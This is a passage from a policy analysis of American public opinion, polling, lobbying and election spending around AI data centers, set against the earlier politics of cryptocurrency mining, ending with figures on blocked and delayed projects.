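Pew asked in the first survey whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in the second whether they use one. The first question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so use may have grown more than the surveys show. Depending on the measure, about two and a half to five times as many Americans use chatbots as use cryptocurrency.

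Trust differs much less. In 2024, 63% of Americans had little or no confidence that the ways to invest in, trade or use cryptocurrency were reliable and safe, according to *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto* (Faverio, 2026). The figure in Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans aren’t confident in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency* (2023) was 75%, but only among people who had heard of cryptocurrency. Counting only such people, the 2024 figure would be about 73%, so distrust barely changed.

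Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, both in 2024 and in 2026. The gap between this figure and the 63% for cryptocurrency means little, because the cryptocurrency question was about the safety of a product and the AI question was about the conduct of companies. The trend is more informative, because trust in the companies didn't rise in those two years even though chatbot use rose by half.

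### Less welcome than a nuclear plant

In March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, a figure that has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

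Gallup (2026) used nearly parallel wording for the two questions, describing the nuclear plant as a way to provide electricity for the country and the data center as a way to support AI technology. People may value electricity more than AI, but that would count against the idea that AI's usefulness protects it from a backlash.

Other pollsters get similar results. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed over 3,200 adults in June and found 65% opposed. Caltech researchers found over 60% opposed to a very large data center in their area, even though more than a quarter chose "not sure".

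Gallup hadn't asked about data centers before, so its survey can't show a trend, but Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracks support for building them in the country. Between December 2025 and April 2026, support fell from 56% to between 47% and 52% among Republican-leaning voters, and from 33% to about 23% among Democratic-leaning voters. This was a fast drop, and it happened while more people were using AI.

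### What opponents say

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) gives the shares of opponents who named each reason, and some named more than one:

- Use of local resources: 50%, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy
- Quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land: 22%
- Cost of living, including utility bills: 20%
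- Pollution, including noise: 16%
- Other economic effects: 14%
- Negative views of AI: 14%

Only a fifth of data center opponents bring up the cost of living without prompting, but when a pollster suggests that data centers raise bills, most people agree. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, in which 67% pointed to rising energy bills. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% said that higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if a developer proposed a data center nearby.

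Gallup's results suggest that protecting people's bills with special electricity rates, as utilities have done, would win over fewer opponents than the majority implied by the Milltown figure. Among people who worry about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% oppose a local data center, compared with 65% of people who don't. The gap is much larger for the environment, with 78% opposed among those who worry about its quality and 52% among those who don't.

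*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that in January, 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People with a grievance probably also read more about it, so the difference doesn't prove that information turns people against data centers. But it is a reason to doubt that opposition will fade once people know more, as companies sometimes hope. Opinion was most favorable on local jobs, with 25% of adults saying data centers were mostly good for them and 15% saying they were mostly bad.

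### Why users still object

A chatbot works just as well when the data center is in another state, so residents who block a local site keep almost all of AI's benefits and avoid all of the site's drawbacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center is worth $20 a year to each of 5 million users, or $100 million in total. It costs each of the 24,000 people who live nearby $500 a year in higher bills, noise and lost views, or $12 million in total. The country gains $88 million a year by building it. But each neighbor loses $500 and would get the same $20 service if the company built somewhere else. All 24,000 could use AI every day and still have good reason to vote against the building. Mining towns were in the same position, because Bitcoin's owners are also spread around the world. AI's greater usefulness raises the total benefit, but it doesn't give the neighbors more reason to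 want the data center near them.

This explains only part of the opposition to data centers, because many people don't support building them elsewhere either. In Change Research's December survey, support for building locally was nine points lower than support for building nationally, among both Republicans (47% versus 56%) and Democrats (24% versus 33%). But that gap is small compared with the opposition, and two-thirds of Democrats didn't support building data centers anywhere in the country.

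Bove's article makes the same point with a more striking number: only 8% of opponents live near a data center. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number seems to count only people who are sure they live near one, while Pew estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles. Bove also gives 8% as the share among all Americans. If both figures are right, opponents are about as likely as other Americans to live near a data center, which agrees with Pew's finding that distance has little effect on opinion. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) quotes Milltown's conclusion that the main causes of opposition are "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness". In Milltown's survey, 59% of voters objected that the gains from AI would mostly go to companies.

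Using AI also doesn't mean approving of it. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear without being requested. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and some must do so because their employer expects it. People can find AI personally helpful and still think it harms society. Three in ten adults think chatbots help their productivity and only 5% think they hurt it, but 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expect a positive one. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 are the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

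People who think badly of cryptocurrency can mostly ignore it, whereas many of AI's critics also use AI. Gallup's *Cryptocurrency Still Has Limited Main Street Appeal* reports that 14% of adults surveyed in June 2025 owned cryptocurrency and 60% had no interest in ever buying it. Of those with no interest, 72% considered it very risky, compared with 42% of owners.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

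Three surveys compare users with nonusers, and they disagree.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* found that people who used AI were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who didn't. Opposition was 64% among nonusers and 60% among both light and heavy users. How much people used AI at the start of the study also didn't predict whether they opposed data centers later. Heavy users did think better of AI in general. In February and March, 34% of them expected its impact to be negative, against 46% of nonusers (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). But even heavy users leaned negative, since only 23% expected a positive impact.

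Caltech researchers found that moderate and heavy AI users were 20% more supportive of data centers than others. The gap was larger in *Americans on AI and Data Centers*, by the commercial research firm Reach3 Insights, where 43% of AI users supported local data centers, compared with 12% of nonusers.

Annenberg's evidence is the best for this purpose because it relates earlier use to later opinion. A comparison at a single moment, like Reach3's, can't show whether using AI makes people accept data centers or whether technology enthusiasts tend to do both.

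Even if chatbot use caused the whole gap of 31 percentage points that Reach3 found, it would not have helped the industry much. The share of adults who use chatbots rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, which would have added about 5 points to support for local data centers (0.31 × 16). University of Virginia researchers put that support at just under half in late 2025 and near 20% in June 2026. They compared different polls, so the true fall may have been smaller, but it was surely more than 5 points.

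### Objections to AI itself

Mining's opponents complained about bills, noise and waste, and some thought bitcoin was pointless or a fraud. AI companies face complaints about their buildings too, but people also fear that AI will take their jobs or befriend their children, and mining did not raise those fears.

Job loss is the most widespread of these concerns. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and CBS News (2026) also found that a majority expect losses. Quinnipiac's respondents had become more likely to think that AI does more harm than good in education. The lawsuits against Character.AI show that worries about children extend well beyond school, but pollsters have asked less about those worries.

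On safety, pollsters usually ask about the speed of AI development. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was advancing too quickly. In a similar YouGov poll a few weeks later, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its questions deserve some suspicion, but its results are similar to those of pollsters who don't.

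The two sets of complaints need different remedies. A special tariff can address complaints about bills, and better fans or a different site can address complaints about noise. Neither helps an accountant who expects AI to replace accountants. That accountant can't vote on whether a company trains its next model but may well get to vote on a data center. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that people far from any site now object because "what they oppose is AI", and that they see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI development.

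It is hard to tell how many opponents think this way. In Gallup's survey, 14% of opponents, or about 10% of all adults, gave a negative view of AI as a reason. University of Virginia researchers asked people to rate five possible influences on their opinion, including the development of AI, and nearly 80% said all five had mattered. A fair estimate is therefore that AI itself is a leading reason for a tenth of adults, though it influences many more.

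Polls about AI are also hard to interpret because "AI" can mean a chatbot, a surveillance camera or a machine that doesn't exist yet, as Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. Protesters' signs feature all of these, and vandals at a Montréal research institute wrote "burn the data centers" on its walls. Respondents who report negative views of AI could have any of them in mind. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that the public mood resembles a moral panic, which AI companies feed because talk of catastrophe advertises how powerful their products are. The polls on data centers fit this poorly, since opponents who explain themselves mostly talk about water, electricity and where they live.

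### Arguments on Reddit

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied unprompted Reddit posts about data centers, which can raise points that pollsters don't think to ask about. They collected 798 posts, with 102,328 comments, and had a language model label each post as against data centers (31%), in favor (12%) or neither (57%). The posts against drew 43,946 comments and those in favor drew 5,154.

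The largest group of opposing posts, 43%, was about water and electricity, as in the polls. The second, 34%, was about secrecy and the way officials approve projects, a complaint that hardly appears in Gallup's list. Another 13% were calls for pauses or other political action, and 8% were about who benefits and who bears the burdens.

The count of opposing posts is probably too high. The researchers instructed the model to label as opposition any post that raised concerns about water, electricity or costs, or that reported the rejection of a data center. A neutral news story about a town council's vote to reject one would therefore count as opposition. The favorable label was also unreliable, since the researchers kept only 12 of the 96 favorable posts when they looked for themes.

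The number of comments is an even weaker measure of opinion, because the model labeled only the posts. A comment defending data centers under a hostile post still counts toward the 43,946. The posts also end in January 2026, before most of this year's moratoriums, and the researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users don't represent the communities affected. The study's most useful finding is the complaint about secrecy, which companies and officials could easily address by publishing their agreements before a vote.

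### What it would cost to buy support

The University of Virginia's researchers asked the 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would require more than $1 million.

About 18% of the sample already supported a local data center. If a $10,000 rebate won over half of the rest, support would reach roughly 59%. The researchers estimate that the rebate would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. Bove reports that opponents delayed or blocked 75 projects worth $130 billion in early 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. The rebate would add about 14% to the cost of a project that size, which is expensive, but the richest companies could perhaps afford it.

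The answers are hypothetical, and people have good reason to ask for a lot when a technology company is paying. Still, the $10,000 median is much more than data centers add to their electricity bills. In the PJM region, data centers' share of capacity costs comes to about $110 a year for each resident, so $10,000 would cover about 90 years. Either most people were bargaining, or they wanted payment for something besides electricity. The median also rose with income, to $50,000 for households earning more than $150,000, so a rebate might work best in poorer counties.

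Less evidence exists on whether lower bills would change minds. OpenAI and Microsoft have publicly promised to cover the energy costs of their data centers, and Meta spent over $6 million on advertisements about the local benefits. Opposition grew anyway, but many people may not know about these promises or believe them. Caltech researchers gave groups of respondents different descriptions of a proposed data center, which made little difference to their views.

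### Party differences

Majorities of both parties oppose local data centers. Gallup found 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposed, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56% to 39%). Conservative Republicans are more likely than moderate ones to oppose a data center in their area (53% to 44%), according to survey data cited by Teirstein and Yoder in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*.

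Opinion on cryptocurrency has become more partisan. Faverio reports that Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to have used it in 2021, but by January 2026, 22% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats had done so, the first partisan gap Pew has found. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 66% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans called it very risky. Gallup suggests that this difference may reflect President Trump's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency.

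Trust in AI companies seems to be changing in the same way. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, according to Pew.

Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch, a group that campaigned for New York's data center moratorium, told Teirstein and Yoder that the dispute reminds him of the early fight over fracking. Many Republicans opposed fracking at first. New York banned it in 2014, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow, but the issue became partisan and only five states have bans today.

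Opinion about data centers could shift the same way, which would help AI companies most in Republican states. So far, trust in the companies has shifted this way, but opinion about data centers has not. Voters in both parties' strongholds rejected data centers in 2026, and Republican opposition to a local data center would have to fall by 13 percentage points to reach 50%.

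## Lobbying, election spending and government support

Most Americans distrust cryptocurrency, yet in 2025 the industry got a friendlier SEC and its first federal statute. Political scientists usually explain victories like this with Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little.

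As a hypothetical example, a new rule might cost five companies $200 million a year each and save 200 million adults $10 a year each. The public would gain $2 billion a year, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars on stopping the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an evening supporting it to save $10.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) adds a condition. Businesses usually get their way on subjects that voters ignore, and lose much of that advantage once voters start paying attention. For a candidate, the calculation is roughly

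net votes from siding with the industry = votes its spending brings in − (voters who dislike the industry × share of them who vote on that issue)

In a hypothetical state with 4 million voters, 2.6 million dislike an industry whose advertising can bring a friendly candidate 40,000 votes. If one in 200 of those opponents votes on the issue, the candidate loses 13,000 votes and still has a net gain of 27,000. If one in 20 does, the candidate loses 130,000 and would be better off without the industry's help, even though the industry is no more unpopular than in the first case.

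People who live next to a cryptocurrency mine are an exception to Olson's pattern because each of them loses a lot and they are few enough to organize easily. This is why towns were the first to act against miners. These neighbors are a tiny share of a state's electorate, so miners had good reason to appeal to state governments.

### Right-to-mine laws

Arkansas passed Act 851 in the closing days of its 2023 legislative session. The act stops local governments from imposing requirements on miners that don't apply to other data centers, and from rezoning land to discriminate against them. It also protects miners from discriminatory electricity rates, which makes it harder for a utility to put them in a separate rate class, as Grant PUD did. Montana passed a similar law that year, and Oklahoma and Louisiana followed in 2024. The Satoshi Action Fund, which lobbies for Bitcoin mining, promoted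 these "right to mine" laws.

In Arkansas the protection lasted about a year in its original form. Residents near several mines complained about constant fan noise and found that their counties could do little about it. Legislators also worried about mines with Chinese owners. Because the 2024 session was for the budget, legislators needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to consider bills on mining, and they got it. In May 2024 Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders signed two laws that gave local governments back the power to regulate mines, required noise reduction and barred owners from certain countries, including China. The rest of the 2023 act stayed in place.

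The original act probably passed so easily because few people outside the industry were following it. It then angered a small number of people who knew which law to blame, a kind of opponent that Olson's argument doesn't cover.

The promise to treat miners like other data centers also protects miners less than it did in 2023. It helped them when towns welcomed data centers, but a town that now bans every large computing site isn't discriminating against miners.

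AI companies have received some protection of this kind. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which covers AI, requires the state to show a compelling public interest before it restricts people's use of their own computers. In 2026, South Dakota's legislature instead protected local governments' authority over data centers.

### The federal survey of miners

Miners were just as effective in court. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires a federal agency to publish its plan and take comments for months before surveying companies, unless the delay would probably harm the public. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration asked the White House budget office for an exception, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the grid. It got approval within days and ordered 82 mining companies to report their electricity use.

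Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day. By March 1 the agency had agreed to stop the survey, destroy the answers it had received, and start again with 60 days of public comment if it still wanted the data.

The miners had a reasonable legal case, since the government had known about mining for years and could have used the normal procedure. But the dispute took eight days, and the people who would have gained from the data (everyone who shares a grid with a mine) had no part in it. More than a year later, New York's study of mining still lacked such data.

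### Fairshake in 2024

Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of the money for Fairshake, a super PAC with one affiliate for each party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent it against candidates who favor strict regulation, and supported allies and potential allies in both parties, a method other industries have since copied.

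Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $132.9 million on 67 House and Senate seats in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent about $10 million helping each of two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, and both won. The super PAC Fairshake also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of the industry, who lost California's Senate primary.

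The advertisements mostly avoided mentioning cryptocurrency and focused on things voters already cared about, such as jobs and the candidates' character. Few voters had strong feelings about tokens, so accepting the industry's help did candidates very little harm, and those who criticized the industry gained too little to make up for the attacks.

Fairshake reported that it had won 91% of its races in 2024 and 86 out of 93, or 92%, in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that these win rates are weak evidence that its spending changed results. In 2026 the network backed 74 clear or likely favorites, who all won, and it won ten of the 18 competitive races. A super PAC that backed the same 74 favorites and chose at random in the other 18 races would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90%. A high win rate may still frighten lawmakers who don't look at how Fairshake achieved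 it, and White, a longtime critic of the industry, thinks that much of its influence in Congress depended on that fear.

### Sherrod Brown's two races

Ohio offers the closest thing to a repeated experiment because the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against the same Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, in two elections. Brown, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was one of cryptocurrency's best-known critics. He lost his seat in 2024, then ran in a 2026 special election for the state's other seat. The vote shares come from Stevenson (2026), *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. The 2026 figures are from election night, with 88% of votes counted.

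| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by cryptocurrency super PACs | $40.1 million | $64 million |
| Brown's share | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| Republican's share | 50.1% (Bernie Moreno) | 46.6% (Jon Husted) |
| Result | Brown lost by 3.6 points | Brown won by 1.9 points |

*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that over $40 million of the $64 million supported Husted and $24 million opposed Brown. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a figure of $55 million, which probably covers only Fairshake's network.

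The industry spent 60% more on the second race and lost, so its money can't have decided both. A Democrat could easily have lost the 2024 race without any cryptocurrency money in it, though Fairshake announced that Brown would leave the Senate "thanks to our efforts." Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points that year, while Brown lost by 3.6 points with $40 million of advertising against him.

In 2026 Trump wasn't on the ballot and had become unpopular. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that this was the biggest factor in the race. The two sides and their allies spent more than $500 million, and the cryptocurrency industry paid for about an eighth of that. Another advertisement late in a campaign like that probably persuades almost nobody. The industry's money may have lost Brown some votes in both years, but we can't tell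 how many from these two results.

Elsewhere the industry suffered mainly because it had favored Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. In 2026 its super PACs spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, and they never spent more than about $1 million on one Democrat in a general election. Fairshake's candidates lost three of its four competitive general elections. One of them was Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates. The industry did better in the competitive primaries, where cryptocurrency super PACs put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million behind winners, and it helped a friendly senator win re-election in Nebraska.

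Cryptocurrency lobbyists are trying to repair relations with the Democrats who will control Congress from January, but Political Wire's excerpt describes "a wall of resentment." Fear of the super PAC Fairshake had probably started to fade before the election, because every Senate Democrat voted against the Clarity Act in September, when Fairshake's reputation was still mostly intact.

### Leading the Future

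AI investors openly copied Fairshake. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws.

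Unlike Fairshake, it soon had a rich opponent from its own industry. This was Public First, a network that wants stricter rules and has significant support from Anthropic. White counts $79 million spent by all AI super PACs in 2026, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. That total combines groups that were working against each other, so it is a poor guide to what the AI industry as a whole wanted.

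The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state safety law for the largest AI developers. In the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him according to Stan, or about $13 million based on Sledge's total for both networks. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

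Afterwards it avoided difficult races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, while $50.7 million had gone to the primaries. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

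Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That is less than a fifth of what Fairshake spent over the same election cycle, which partly explains the group's poor results. It reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

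Hashim thinks the group misjudged both its own employees and an electorate that wants AI regulated. His newsletter's reporting may have helped provoke the revolt at OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the evidence supports him. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which seems unlikely to discourage anyone from regulating AI.

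The existence of Public First matters more for the future than any of these races. Fairshake could threaten a lawmaker because nobody offered comparable sums to cryptocurrency's critics. A lawmaker who proposes AI safety rules in 2028 can expect millions of dollars in spending both for and against their campaign.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left after the election, and Hashim expects it to return with a more partisan plan.

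### Data centers as a campaign issue

No candidate for a major office won in 2024 by promising to restrict Bitcoin mining, but several candidates who promised to restrict data centers won in 2026. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes most of them.

| Office | Winner, all Democrats | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Texas | Gina Hinojosa | Asked for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions |
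| Senator from Texas | James Talarico | Wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them |
| Governor of Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Wants to pause construction across the state |
| Governor of Maine | Hannah Pingree | Wants to pause construction across the state |
| Senator from Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed | Supported a local moratorium and wants federal regulation |
| Senator from Ohio | Sherrod Brown | Attacked Husted's support for them |

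The Texas tax exemption suggests why the subject worked for Talarico. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will soon cost the state $3.3 billion, and a local organizer told Ruddock that rural voters connected this with the closing of their schools. People who don't live near a data center can have the same complaint.

Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's private electric utility, for the first time since 1996. They took two of its five seats in special elections in 2025 and a third in 2026. This is the best evidence that electricity costs influenced votes, because the commission's main job is setting rates. But Georgia Power's rates had risen several times, partly to pay for the Vogtle nuclear plant, and voters could be angry about their bills without deciding how much of the increase was due to data centers.

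The evidence is much weaker for the other offices. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. That is plausible, but Democrats won almost every close race. They also took Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, and the Ohio governorship from a Republican ticket led by the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that very rich donors of all kinds did badly. Voters were also worried about grocery prices, corruption and the conduct of immigration agents, and Ruddock herself warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

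Candidates also combined data centers with other issues, so voters who seemed to respond to data centers may have been responding to something else. El-Sayed presented data centers as part of the high cost of living. Associated Press' *Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats* (2026) lists Husted's support for data centers as one of three lines of attack against him in Ohio, along with a statehouse bribery scandal and a controversial donor. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, attribute Brown's victory to affordability.

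Ohio's local ballot measures suggest that far more people opposed data centers than chose a senator on that basis. Restrictions on data centers passed with more than 70% of the vote in towns such as Urbana and Pataskala, while Brown got less than half the statewide vote in the Senate race. Those towns aren't typical of Ohio, but a good number of their residents must have voted against data centers and for Husted.

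Measuring the effect properly would require comparing places near proposed data centers with similar places elsewhere, and accounting for how each voted in earlier elections. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that opposing data centers didn't prevent anyone in the table from winning. Politicians will draw their own conclusions from those wins, whether or not the issue gained anyone votes. Hinojosa and Bottoms will govern two of the states where companies most want to build data centers.

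### Federal preemption

AI companies want Congress to stop states from regulating them, as Arkansas stopped its local governments from regulating crypto miners. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says a main purpose of the super PACs that OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz support is to block state AI rules.

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill late that year and failed again. In December 2025 Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from them, and request a proposal that Congress could pass.

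An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much a state wants federal money. Trump also ordered that the proposal to Congress leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. These exemptions cover most of the complaints that have hurt AI companies so far, so the moratoriums, special tariffs and state lawsuits over children would all have a good chance of surviving. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

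The lopsided Senate vote shows how different this campaign is from the one in Arkansas, where Act 851 passed before most residents had heard of it. The attempt to preempt state AI laws drew opposition from governors, attorneys general and parents' groups from both parties, who all had something definite to lose. Hashim now considers preemption without an equally strong federal standard "untenable". Companies could still accept some federal safety rules in exchange for states giving up some of theirs, a weaker bargain. The larger companies might gain a lot from following one set of rules.

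### The administration

The Trump administration has supported the construction of AI data centers since it took office. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand and to make federal land available for them. The administration has been more careful about electricity bills. In January 2026, Trump wrote that he never wanted Americans to pay more for power because of data centers, and that technology companies had to pay their own way.

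Trump's language on the dangers of AI changed several times within ten weeks. In mid-September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and began the SEC's campaign against token sales when he chaired that agency. The task force held its first meeting that month, Hashim and Irwin report. It commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked the defense official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents.

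In early November, Trump told reporters he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he assured foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

The administration no longer treats the subject as nonsense, but so far the change is mostly in tone, because a study and a reporting system don't limit what companies may build. The change also doesn't address the complaints about water, land and power that local opponents mention most.

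### Reasons for federal support to last, and to fail

Federal support for AI has been steadier than support for cryptocurrency, which depended on which party ran the SEC. President Biden ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal sites for AI data centers, and President Trump revoked that order in July but replaced it with his own. Both presidents cited competition with other countries, above all China, as a reason. That rivalry will outlast this administration. It is also more useful to AI companies than to cryptocurrency miners, who were hurt by it in Arkansas when legislators learned that some mines had Chinese owners.

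Growth is another reason. Five technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.3% of yearly US output, though they spent some of it abroad. A president who stopped that investment would risk a recession. Stopping Bitcoin mining never carried that risk because the industry is far too small. But this protection depends on investment staying high, so it would be weakest in a downturn, when companies would most need help.

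Military use probably secures support for AI research more than for the current scale of construction. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those contracts total at most 0.2% of what the five technology companies invested that year. The government could supply the armed forces from a few well-guarded sites and let towns refuse any others. Military demand also doesn't protect every company. In early 2026 the department broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models.

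The main threat to federal support for AI is that voters have started paying attention. Most voters in both parties oppose local data centers, and the super PACs meant to make politicians afraid of regulating AI have not done so. From January, the new Democratic majorities in Congress can hold hearings and refuse to preempt state AI laws, though until January 2029 Trump can veto any restrictions they pass. Republicans in Congress will also have to consider their own voters.

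Even a president who keeps supporting AI controls only some of what a data center needs. Federal agencies can offer land and approve permits faster, but states and towns mostly decide zoning and electricity rates. In Georgia, the new majority on the Public Service Commission will strongly influence how much data centers pay for power.

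## What the backlash can do to frontier AI investment

Local opposition can lead a government to refuse an AI company's site, delay it, make its electricity more expensive or take away a tax break. Lenders who worry about any of these can charge higher interest. Whether AI companies then build less depends on how these costs compare with the hundreds of billions of dollars they already spend each year.

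### The $64 billion figure and newer counts

News articles often say that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of data center projects. That figure, from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, combines $18 billion of blocked projects with $46 billion of delayed ones. The research ran from May 2024 to March 2025, before most of the moratoriums.

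Even the $18 billion in blocked projects overstates what the industry lost. Most of it was a $14 billion project in Arizona that Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, which Data Center Watch counts separately. Another developer, DC Blox, returned to its site near Richmond, Virginia, with a smaller building. Without the Tract and DC Blox projects, the blocked total was about $3.3 billion. Over half of the delayed total was a $24.7 billion campus in Prince William County, Virginia. Another delayed project, in Powhatan County, had already won its vote.

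Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* then found $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in one quarter, nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total in its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reported almost as much in three months as in all of 2025. These summaries don't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, but other sources count cancellations:

- Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) uses figures from Heatmap Pro, a data service.
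- Fortune (2026) adds the first quarter of 2026.
- Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports a count by Relae, a climate services company.

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Blocked or delayed | Canceled or stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–March 2025 | $64 billion | $18 billion of the total | Data Center Watch |
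| All of 2025 | At least 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 GW | Fortune; Gizmodo |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, $130 billion | More than 20 projects | Data Center Watch; Fortune |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | – | TechSpot |
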